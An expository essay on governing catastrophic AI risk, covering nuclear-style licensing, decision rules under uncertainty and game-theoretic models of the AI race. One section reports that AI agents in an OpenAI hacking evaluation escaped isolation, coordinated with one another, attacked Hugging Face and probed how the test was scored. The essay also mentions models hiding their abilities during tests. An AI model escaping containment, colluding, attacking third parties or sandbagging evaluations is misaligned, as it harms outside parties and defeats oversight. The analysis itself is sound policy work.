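Developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can explain only a little of how it reaches an answer. Unlike a reactor's designers, they have no drawing they can check for a shared cable. This makes it hard to write a fixed list of accidents that the system must survive, as nuclear regulators do for reactors. Touzet and colleagues add that AI models can find ways around safety rules, so a barrier that looks sound on paper may fail.

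Nuclear regulators can also plan for failure, because the harm from a reactor accident has limits. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that AI developers' frameworks concentrate on prevention and contain much less about what happens if prevention fails. It proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. They might put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. These commitments could limit the damage from a cyberattack, but no emergency plan helps after extinction or a permanent loss of control.

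### When the system works against its barriers

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested another engineering assumption. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was probably to find out how the test was scored.

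If 1,200 isolated agents each had a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape is about 11%, and the chance that two or more would is under 1%. Hundreds of escapes would be practically impossible. But if the first agent to find a way out can tell the others, one escape can quickly become hundreds. The barriers between the agents and the barrier around the test then depend on each other, as a reactor's safety barriers do when they share a power cable.

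The floodwater at Fukushima also defeated several safeguards at once, but an AI agent can search for ways past its safeguards, trying one route after another and learning from each failure. A barrier that stopped the first hundred attempts may therefore be more likely to fail on the next, so a long record of success is less reassuring for that barrier than it would be for a valve.

This was one incident in a test that encouraged hacking, so nobody can estimate from it how often a released model would behave the same way. Cybersecurity specialists already deal with opponents who adapt, and they plan their defences from the attacker's point of view. Their methods may suit AI better than a reactor engineer's failure rates, although Touzet and colleagues note that cybersecurity also has poor data and models that quickly go out of date.

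### A forecast beside a reactor limit

Experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe cover different periods, while safety limits usually apply to a single year. Assuming a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe each year given that none has happened yet, makes the forecasts easier to compare. In the table, "this century" counts as 75 years.

| Judgement | Original figure | Equivalent chance per year |
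|---|---|---|
| Forecasting-tournament participants, on extinction | roughly 3% this century | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, on extinction | more than 10% in ten years | more than 1 in 100 |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, on at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 21.5% in five years | about 1 in 21 |

Britain's upper limit on the risk of death to a member of the public living near a large industrial plant is one in 10,000 a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it equals the chance that it happens. Even the lowest of these estimates is about four times the British limit and 40 times the stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations. To meet the British limit, the forecast chance of extinction over the century would have to be below about 0.75%.

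A limit on individual risk can be too lenient for disasters that kill only some people. If the catastrophes in the Saeri survey each killed exactly a million people at random, an average person's chance of dying in one would be about six in a million a year. That is well below the British limit, yet few governments would accept a one-in-21 chance each year of losing a million people.

The figures also come from different kinds of reasoning. A core-damage frequency is calculated for one plant, and engineers who doubt a pump's failure rate can substitute another and recalculate. A forecast of extinction is a person's degree of belief about a single future that all developers shape together, so it doesn't show which company should change what.

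A regulator would have to divide any overall limit on the probability of catastrophe among the models in use. If the limit were one in 10,000 a year and there were 50 models, an equal share for each would be one in 500,000 a year. Showing with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a model met its share would take about 1.5 million years of operation without a catastrophe. AI developers cannot instead calculate the risk from component failure rates, the way aircraft engineers do.

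The comparison is still useful for checking whether someone's views are consistent. Anyone who believes one of the extinction forecasts and accepts the British limit must conclude that the AI industry as a whole exceeds that limit.

### Is such a regime still worth building?

The best reason to build a licensing system is that it would require the developer to show that a model is safe. When nobody can settle how dangerous a model is, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. At present, a company can usually go ahead unless someone else shows that it should not. Under a licensing system, a lack of evidence about the model's safety would count against release.

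Written risk models would also give outsiders something to check. A critic who thinks a developer has overestimated its defences could point to the relevant step and change the number. Like the Reactor Safety Study, an AI risk model could draw attention to a weak barrier even if its overall probability estimate is wrong.

Opponents can reply that people trust numerical risk estimates more than they should. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A developer that must keep its estimated risk below one in 10,000 also has a strong reason to choose assumptions that produce an estimate of one in 12,000. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, avoids this problem by requiring evidence from tests, measurements or observations to certify a submarine, rather than estimated probabilities, which nobody can verify.

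AI developers cannot yet provide comparable evidence about the worst dangers. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some extremely severe harms must be zero, and call for research into provably safe AI systems. Taken literally, their standard would rule out any current model capable of such harm, and no reactor could meet it either. Touzet and colleagues also expect risk estimates to become less reliable if models learn to hide their abilities during tests.

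The objections are strongest against a regulator that adds up uncertain estimates and declares the total safe. They are much weaker against one that uses risk models to find dangers, demands better evidence about them and refuses permission when a developer can't provide it.

But refusing approval works best when it prevents the hazard, as it does with a reactor. If a regulator blocks an AI model, a company in another country may build something similar, perhaps with less care. Developers already allow for this. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without them, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause.

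Suppose a regulator is considering a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a foreign rival will behave the same way whatever the regulator decides, refusing the model removes that 2%. But suppose the rival would hold back if the model were approved, and would have an 80% chance of building its own if it were refused. If the rival's model had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance after a refusal would be 2.4%, higher than the 2% from approval. Inspecting the model more closely could improve the 2% estimate, but the regulator would not learn from it what the rival will do.

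## How can one choose when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

A regulator who refuses a dangerous model may face a rival's version of it, and nobody can say with much confidence how likely either model is to cause a catastrophe. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing in this situation, only some of which need probabilities. The rules can give different answers to the same problem, so it helps to try them all on one small example.

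### Race, pace or halt

A government can race to build advanced AI, pace its development so that safety work can keep up, or halt. The result depends on which of three states the world is in. In state A, the danger of catastrophe is low. In state B, it is high, but rivals would follow the government's restraint. In state C, it is high and rivals would keep racing, perhaps because they fear falling behind.

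| | A: danger low | B: danger high, rivals follow | C: danger high, rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Pace | 70 | 20 | −100 |
| Halt | 50 | 60 | −100 |

The payoffs are invented, with −100 standing for extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Racing brings the largest gains if AI is fairly safe and ends in catastrophe if it isn't. Halting gives up much of the gain in A but does best in B. In C, the rivals cause the catastrophe whatever the government does.

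The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If A has a probability of 60% and B and C have 20% each, racing has an expected value of 20, pacing 26 and halting 22, so the government should pace.

State C lowers the value of all three options by the same amount, so their order depends only on the odds of A against B. Racing has the highest expected value if A is more than four times as likely as B, pacing if A is between two and four times as likely, and halting if A is less than twice as likely. Two officials could therefore disagree completely about the probability of C and still choose the same policy, as long as their odds of A against B fell in the same range. If both thought the danger was probably low, but one put the odds at five to one and the other at three to one, the first would choose racing and the second pacing.

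There are two common arguments for maximising expected value. One is that people who do so can expect to do better in the long run, which is little reassurance if the gamble could end in extinction. The other derives the rule from basic principles of consistent preference, but some people still find its consequences hard to accept. Stefánsson points out that an expected-value maximiser must accept some chance of human extinction in return for raising the world's income by 0.1%. He adds that people cross the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, although a car might kill them. But unlike a pedestrian, who risks only her own life, a government would be risking everyone's.

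Under expected value, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 50% is also as valuable as cutting it from 1% to zero, though many people would pay more for the second. Officials, by contrast, often ignore any risk below some tiny threshold. Stefánsson warns that a regulator who dismisses the risk from each chemical separately may ignore a serious risk from all of them together. A regulator who assesses AI models one at a time could make the same mistake.

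### Doing without probabilities

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the government could rule out state C, it would halt, because the worst outcome of halting is 50, compared with 20 for pacing and −100 for racing. If C is possible, the worst outcome of every option is −100, so the rule gives no guidance.

A small change would break this tie. If halting scored −101 in state C, because the country would also be poorer when the catastrophe came, halting would rank last under maximin, however unlikely C was. Maximin suits people who want a guaranteed minimum, but they may not be able to get one in a world with reckless rivals.

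The statistician Leonard Savage described another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. In A, racing is best at 100, so pacing has a regret of 30 and halting 50. In B, halting is best at 60, so pacing has a regret of 40 and racing 160. In C, the government's choice makes no difference, so every option has a regret of zero. The largest regret is therefore 160 for racing, 40 for pacing and 50 for halting. Under minimax regret, the government should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is pacing.

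This compromise depends heavily on the invented numbers. If halting were worth 65 in state A instead of 50, its largest regret would be 35 and the government should halt. There would also no longer be any odds at which pacing had the highest expected value. The government would maximize expected value by racing if A were more than about 4.6 times as likely as B, and by halting otherwise. So the case for pacing rests largely on how much the world would lose by halting if AI turned out to be safe, which is as disputed as the danger.

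More strangely, the option that minimizes maximum regret can change when a rejected option becomes unavailable. Suppose the original payoffs hold but a new law forbids racing. The best available result in A is now 70, from pacing, so halting has a regret of only 20 there. Pacing still has a regret of 40 in B. Under minimax regret, the government should therefore switch from pacing to halting because it has lost an option it had already rejected. A defender might say that people can only regret missing what was possible, which is a fair account of regret but an odd reason to change a national policy.

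### Working with a range

People who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Stefánsson gives the example of a climate catastrophe with a probability between 10% and 20%. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility. For each option, one calculates the expected value under every probability in the range and notes the lowest. One then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

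To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out state C and suppose that the probability of B is between 10% and 30%. As that probability rises, the expected value of racing falls from 80 to 40, that of pacing falls from 65 to 55, and that of halting rises from 51 to 53. The lowest values for racing, pacing and halting are 40, 55 and 51, so the government should pace. If the probability could be as high as 40%, the lowest values would be 20, 50 and 51, and the government should halt.

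Under this rule, the dispute is therefore about which estimates belong in the range. AI researchers' estimates have run from 0% to 100%, and a range that wide turns the rule back into maximin. Leaving out the extreme estimates avoids this, but someone has to decide which ones are too extreme to include.

Stefánsson thinks the rule is arguably too cautious and mentions a version that also gives some weight to the best case. With a range of 10% to 30%, a government would race if it gave more than half the weight to each option's best case. The weight expresses how optimistic the government is, and no evidence about AI can settle what it should be.

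### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the most familiar rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Philosophers and lawyers disagree on its wording, but it broadly holds that when the science is uncertain, people should take special care over actions that could end in catastrophe. Its strongest form forbids anyone from going ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. A government that halts AI may delay medical treatments or leave AI development to a careless rival, so it cannot prove that halting is safe.

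In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein proposed a narrower version. He argued that officials should give an unlikely catastrophe its full weight, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never seen. They should also count knock-on effects such as panic and economic collapse, and pay for a margin of safety, as householders pay for insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to guard against the worst case, provided officials also consider the cost of the precaution and the worst outcome it might cause.

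The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set out conditions under which maximin makes sense. The probabilities must be unreliable, the other options must risk disaster, and people must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. The first two conditions fit AI reasonably well. The third is the most disputed, because people who favour rapid development expect enormous gains. And if state C is a real possibility, halting doesn't guarantee a minimum.

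### When the worst case has no limit

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published an argument about climate change that, if correct, makes the exact probabilities of disaster matter much less. The argument depends on the shape of a probability distribution's tail, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of losing £1 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely. The first loss adds £100 million to the expected loss, the next adds £10 million and the one after that £1 million. This is called a thin tail, and the total barely exceeds £111 million however far the series runs. If each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, the tail is fat. Every step then adds another £100 million, and the total keeps growing for as long as larger losses are possible.

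Weitzman showed that fat tails can come from ignorance alone. People who have to learn from a short record how widely outcomes vary cannot rule out very wide variation, so they must give extreme outcomes more probability than they would if they understood the process well. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that extra consumption becomes more valuable without limit as a person's consumption falls towards zero. The expected benefit of passing a little more wealth to the future then becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", means that society should give up almost everything it has to make ruin slightly less likely.

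He did not recommend taking it literally. The sum becomes finite if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and the philosopher John Broome, whom Stefánsson cites, thinks there must be one because humans are a finite species on a finite planet. In the example, a ceiling of £1,000 trillion, more than all the world's wealth, stops the series after seven steps at £700 million. But the answer then depends on the ceiling. For human extinction, the ceiling is far higher if we count all the people who might have lived later than if we count only the eight billion or so alive now.

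William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that people do not behave as if they would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything. Asteroids and engineered diseases could also end civilisation, and the theorem would justify spending the entire budget on each of them. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of extra consumption stays finite as consumption falls to zero, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. If advanced AI could also prevent other extinctions, then halting it has a fat tail too. Both options would then have infinite expected losses, and a government could not choose between them by subtracting one from the other.

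Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to keep extreme outcomes in a calculation even when they are unlikely, but a government cannot use it to work out how much to give up to avoid them.

### Testing a plan against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, starts from the plan instead of the forecast. This approach later became known as robust decision making. Mengesha contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, which tends to end in deadlock when people cannot agree on a forecast, or in overconfidence when they agree on a wrong one.

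Analysts begin by asking the people involved what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about. They build a computer model that links these, and run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a signal to watch for and a response to it, and test it again. They use probabilities late, if at all, when they can ask whether the conditions that make the plan fail are likely enough to be worth guarding against.

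David Groves, Lempert and colleagues used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan relied on recycling more water and storing more underground, but climate models gave different forecasts of how much rain the region would get. The team tested the plan against about 200 futures. The plan did badly mainly in those where the climate became much drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The team then tried additions such as using water more efficiently, catching more storm water, and monitoring supplies so that the agency could invest more if they ran short. Plans that changed in response to events generally performed better than the fixed one. A manager who doubted the most pessimistic climate forecast could still support such a plan.

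One can apply the idea to the race, pace and halt example by requiring an option to come within 45 points of the best result in every state. Only pacing passes, because racing falls 160 points short in B and halting falls 50 short in A. With a tolerance of 55 points, halting would pass too, so whoever sets the tolerance still has to make a judgement. All three options pass in C because they are equally disastrous there, so an analyst would look for a fourth option, such as stronger defences against a rival's AI.

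The water agency had a decent model of how rain becomes groundwater, but no one has a comparable model of how the danger from AI changes with the speed of development. A computer can simulate a thousand futures, but if they all share a mistaken assumption, a plan that does well in all of them may be no safer than an untested one.

### The value of waiting

A plan that can respond to new information is worth more than one that can't. In the example, if we again leave out state C and suppose that A is three times as likely as B, pacing is the best fixed choice, with an expected value of 57.5. If the government could find out which state it was in before choosing, it would race in A and halt in B, for an expected value of 90. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 32.5 points for that information, but less for a test that is sometimes wrong.

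The main argument for keeping options open is that a government that pauses AI development can usually resume it later, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. But a pause can also close off options, and Bostrom (2026) lists ways this could happen in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving society no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

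Delaying advanced AI also lets people die if the AI would have saved them. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, their life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below about 33% for a launch to raise life expectancy.

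A government can also delay a launch. In Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research advances, while one in 40 people die each year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one in 40. This barely matches the share of people who would die during that year, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk is 5%, it is best to launch at once.

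In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best course is often to build it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, much as the water agency would invest more if supplies ran short.

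The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times as high. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but over the first few years a delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies. In the 20% example, another year of safety work would then be well worth the delay.

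The moral assumptions matter even more. Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long delay. Replying to readers' comments, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that his assumption is the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The result also depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. Bostrom acknowledges that if other medical advances cut deaths from ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

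The economist Charles Jones examined a similar trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where the main benefit is higher income rather than longer life expectancy. In his basic example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and society has to decide how long to run it. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. Jones estimates that this ratio is now about six, and it rises as people become richer.

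How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. On one common assumption, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time incomes have grown about 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If extra money loses its appeal faster, society should stop after four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. The yearly danger from AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumption about money. If AI can also reduce mortality, people are willing to accept much more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their appeal in the way extra money does.

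### Acting before the experts agree

AI governance researchers have used a simple form of scenario testing to compare three broad strategies, varying how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon transformative AI arrives. Under cooperative development, several developers would work within common rules and build defences early. Under strategic advantage, one country or alliance would try to gain a commanding lead. Under a global moratorium, all countries would stop work on the most advanced systems.

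They judged cooperation best if more than 20 years remain, however hard the safety problem is. With less time, the case for seeking an advantage becomes stronger, unless safety is so difficult that even the winner would lose control. In that case they favoured a moratorium. They also thought a failed moratorium could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than the rest. Because switching from cooperation to another strategy is easier than switching back, they suggested that people who are unsure should cooperate by default.

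These results are the researchers' own judgements, not the output of a computer model. They assumed all three strategies were achievable, although they thought a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve. Two variables are few enough to reason through by hand, but fourteen variables with three possible values each would produce almost five million combinations.

A government can avoid part of the dispute by looking for measures that would be worth taking in nearly every case. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace AI development. The report offers 23 "low-regret" measures, chosen to pass five tests:

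- They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- They should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They should not create a regulator whose powers somebody is likely to misuse.

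One of the measures is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Its experts would be useful against other AI risks even if AI never learned to do its own research. Another measure is research into verification, which means ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Some of that money would be wasted if the danger turned out to be low, but if the danger were high, the research could make possible an agreement that rivals could not otherwise reach.

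Some of the other measures fit the label less well. Seven of them are meant to extend America's lead over China, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Fist and colleagues argue that a bigger lead would give the United States more time and leverage. But if China would otherwise have followed American restraint, as rivals do in state B, tighter controls might make it less willing to do so, and the regret could be large.

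Fist and colleagues propose an "if-then" arrangement for slowing AI itself. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed that line, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into new uses for existing AI. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach the line can still agree on what to do if it does, although they also have to agree on where to draw it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, they say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks.

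Whatever rule or plan a government adopts, somebody has to understand the problem well enough to apply it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, proposes a way to check that understanding. A decision-maker would have to show that she understands the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. She would have to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also record what she does not understand and whether that matters.

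The method includes looking for simplifications that are false but may be close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The race, pace and halt table makes many of these. For example, it has only three states, and it treats a rival's behaviour as a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what we choose. A minister who can explain the table but cannot say when its simplifications would mislead her does not understand it well enough to act on it.

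The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its software, and on the argument that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone. In the first case, a decision-maker can rely partly on measurements of the system. In the second, there is no system to measure, so she has to rely on theory, even though the much higher stakes call for more rigour. The researchers showed that they could write tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but they have not yet given the tests to anyone.

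## Does rivalry force each side to race?

A rival also decides how fast to build AI, and its choice may depend on what it expects others to do. People who favour fast development often argue that a country therefore has to race, because if it holds back, its rival will build advanced AI first. Whether that is true depends on the payoffs, as with the two petrol stations.

### Three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that can develop AGI at a baseline pace or speed up by moving resources away from safety. The first to develop it receives *A*. The other can adopt the technology later and receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country is first with probability *x*, less than a half. If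 either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one in four. A country that races against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from a half to three quarters. Winning is worth 80 points more than losing, so the added chance is worth 20 points. If *c* is 10, the country does better by racing.

| Danger costs 10 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
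|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is the dominant strategy, as price-cutting was in the first petrol-station example, so both countries race and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get from mutual restraint. AI is like this only if the prize is large, speed buys a good chance of winning it, and haste adds only modestly to the danger. Promises are little use, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. The remedy is enforcement, and in this example a penalty of more than 10 points for racing would make mutual restraint stable.

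If the danger costs 30 instead, the game changes.

| Danger costs 30 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Racing against a cautious rival now loses 10 points. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and a country that holds back only reduces its chance of winning. This is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The remedy is therefore reassurance, and once each side trusts the other, neither needs a penalty to keep it from racing. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable whenever *c* exceeds (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

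Abraham and colleagues assume that two racers create no more danger than one, a simplification they say others might change. Suppose instead that both countries lose 10 points if one races but 50 if both race, perhaps because each keeps cutting safety to stay ahead of the other.

| One racer costs 10, two cost 50 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
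| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

This is *chicken*, named after the game in which drivers speed towards each other to see who will swerve. Each country wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. A country that irreversibly commits to racing can force its rival to choose between 30 for holding back and 10 for racing. If both try this, they get the worst outcome. Both would be safer if they committed to restraint before either started racing, but the commitment must be binding, since each would gain by breaking it.

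Learning that a rival is more likely to hold back can therefore have opposite effects. If a country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two thirds, it should race in this game of chicken but hold back in the trust dilemma. Below two thirds, it should do the opposite in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its opinion of the rival makes no difference. If each racer added more than 20 points of danger, neither country would want to race, whatever the other did.

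### Holding back year after year

Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country gets a smaller return from ordinary progress in AI. The countries might agree to hold back until one of them races, after which both would race permanently.

Suppose the payoffs when AGI arrives are those of the prisoner's dilemma above. Before then, each country gets 5 points a year if both hold back and 3 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 105 points on average and breaking it about 82. If the chance is 60% a year, keeping it is worth about 63 and breaking it about 65. A country then does better by cheating, because there may be little time left before AGI in which it could be punished.

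The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating. If both knew which round would be the last, both would cheat in it, because neither could be punished afterward. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they would cheat from the start.

### If the prize is huge, so is the danger

The RAND model lets an analyst choose the prize and the danger separately. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are connected. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overpower any rival's armed forces, but such a system would also be a deadly threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. To put one country decisively ahead, its abilities would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. A rival that saw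 the project coming might go to war to stop it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states that care most about survival face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. This threshold is far lower than the two thirds in the earlier example, which is also a trust dilemma.

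The argument gives good reason to think that the danger grows with the prize, but it does not prove that the danger grows faster than the prize. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A leader who expects to be in charge of the system may also care little about the threat to democracy.

A state could rationally race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Americans consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice. They should hold back if they put the chance of China building it below 10%.

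Whether a pause is stable also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Suppose that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and both get zero. A side that builds it alone has a probability *d* of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*, and otherwise wins *W*. It is better off pausing if *d* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). If *d* is 10%, *D* has to be more than nine times *W*. At 3%, *D* has to be more than about 32 times *W*, and at 50%, it only has to be greater than *W*.

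This condition leaves out the harm from losing to a rival, because a side that is sure its rival will pause does not fear losing. But that harm affects how sure a side must be before it should pause. Suppose winning is a gain of 10, a catastrophe is a loss of 200, *d* is 10%, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If being beaten by the rival is a loss of 10, a side should pause when it thinks there is more than a 45% chance that its rival will. If it is a loss of 50, the threshold rises to about 71%. So fear of the rival cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still start a race. The claim by some critics of racing that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma holds only for people who think a catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to meet the condition.

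*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, builds up a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side sabotages the other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

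Some of the disagreement among these models is only about names. The coordination game in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model has the same structure as the trust dilemma in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*. But cooperation means different things in the two models. In the RAND model, two cautious countries still develop AGI and one of them still wins, so restraint is closer to pacing development than halting it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, neither country builds superintelligence. The loser in the RAND model also gets some benefit from the technology, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. An official could therefore accept the RAND argument for restraint without accepting a halt.

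### Is it safer to know how close the rival is?

In these games, each side can only race or hold back, but a real developer can cut safety by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice: A Model of Artificial Intelligence Development* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies several teams that trade safety for speed because each wants to build the first powerful AI. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own.

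A simple case with two teams shows how this can happen. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level, both between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the higher ability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise.

If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead and still finish first, even if the other team takes no precautions. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster is about 67%.

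If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Each team gains less from cutting safety, because the gap in ability may be too wide for the cut to change who wins.

Hostility affects how far the weaker team will go to avoid losing. If each team valued its rival's safe win half as much as its own, the weaker team would be less willing to cut safety to overtake the leader. The leader with a 0.3 lead could then choose a safety level of 0.6, which would reduce the chance of disaster to 40%.

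*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states racing for a dangerous military technology may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but take greater risks if they learn that they are close. In the paper's two-team example, a known lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster, and a known lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning.

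These models mainly deal with information about abilities, but in a trust dilemma each side most needs to know whether the other intends to hold back. Inspectors who visited a rival's laboratory might learn about both its abilities and its intentions, and their report could reduce fear about one while increasing fear about the other.

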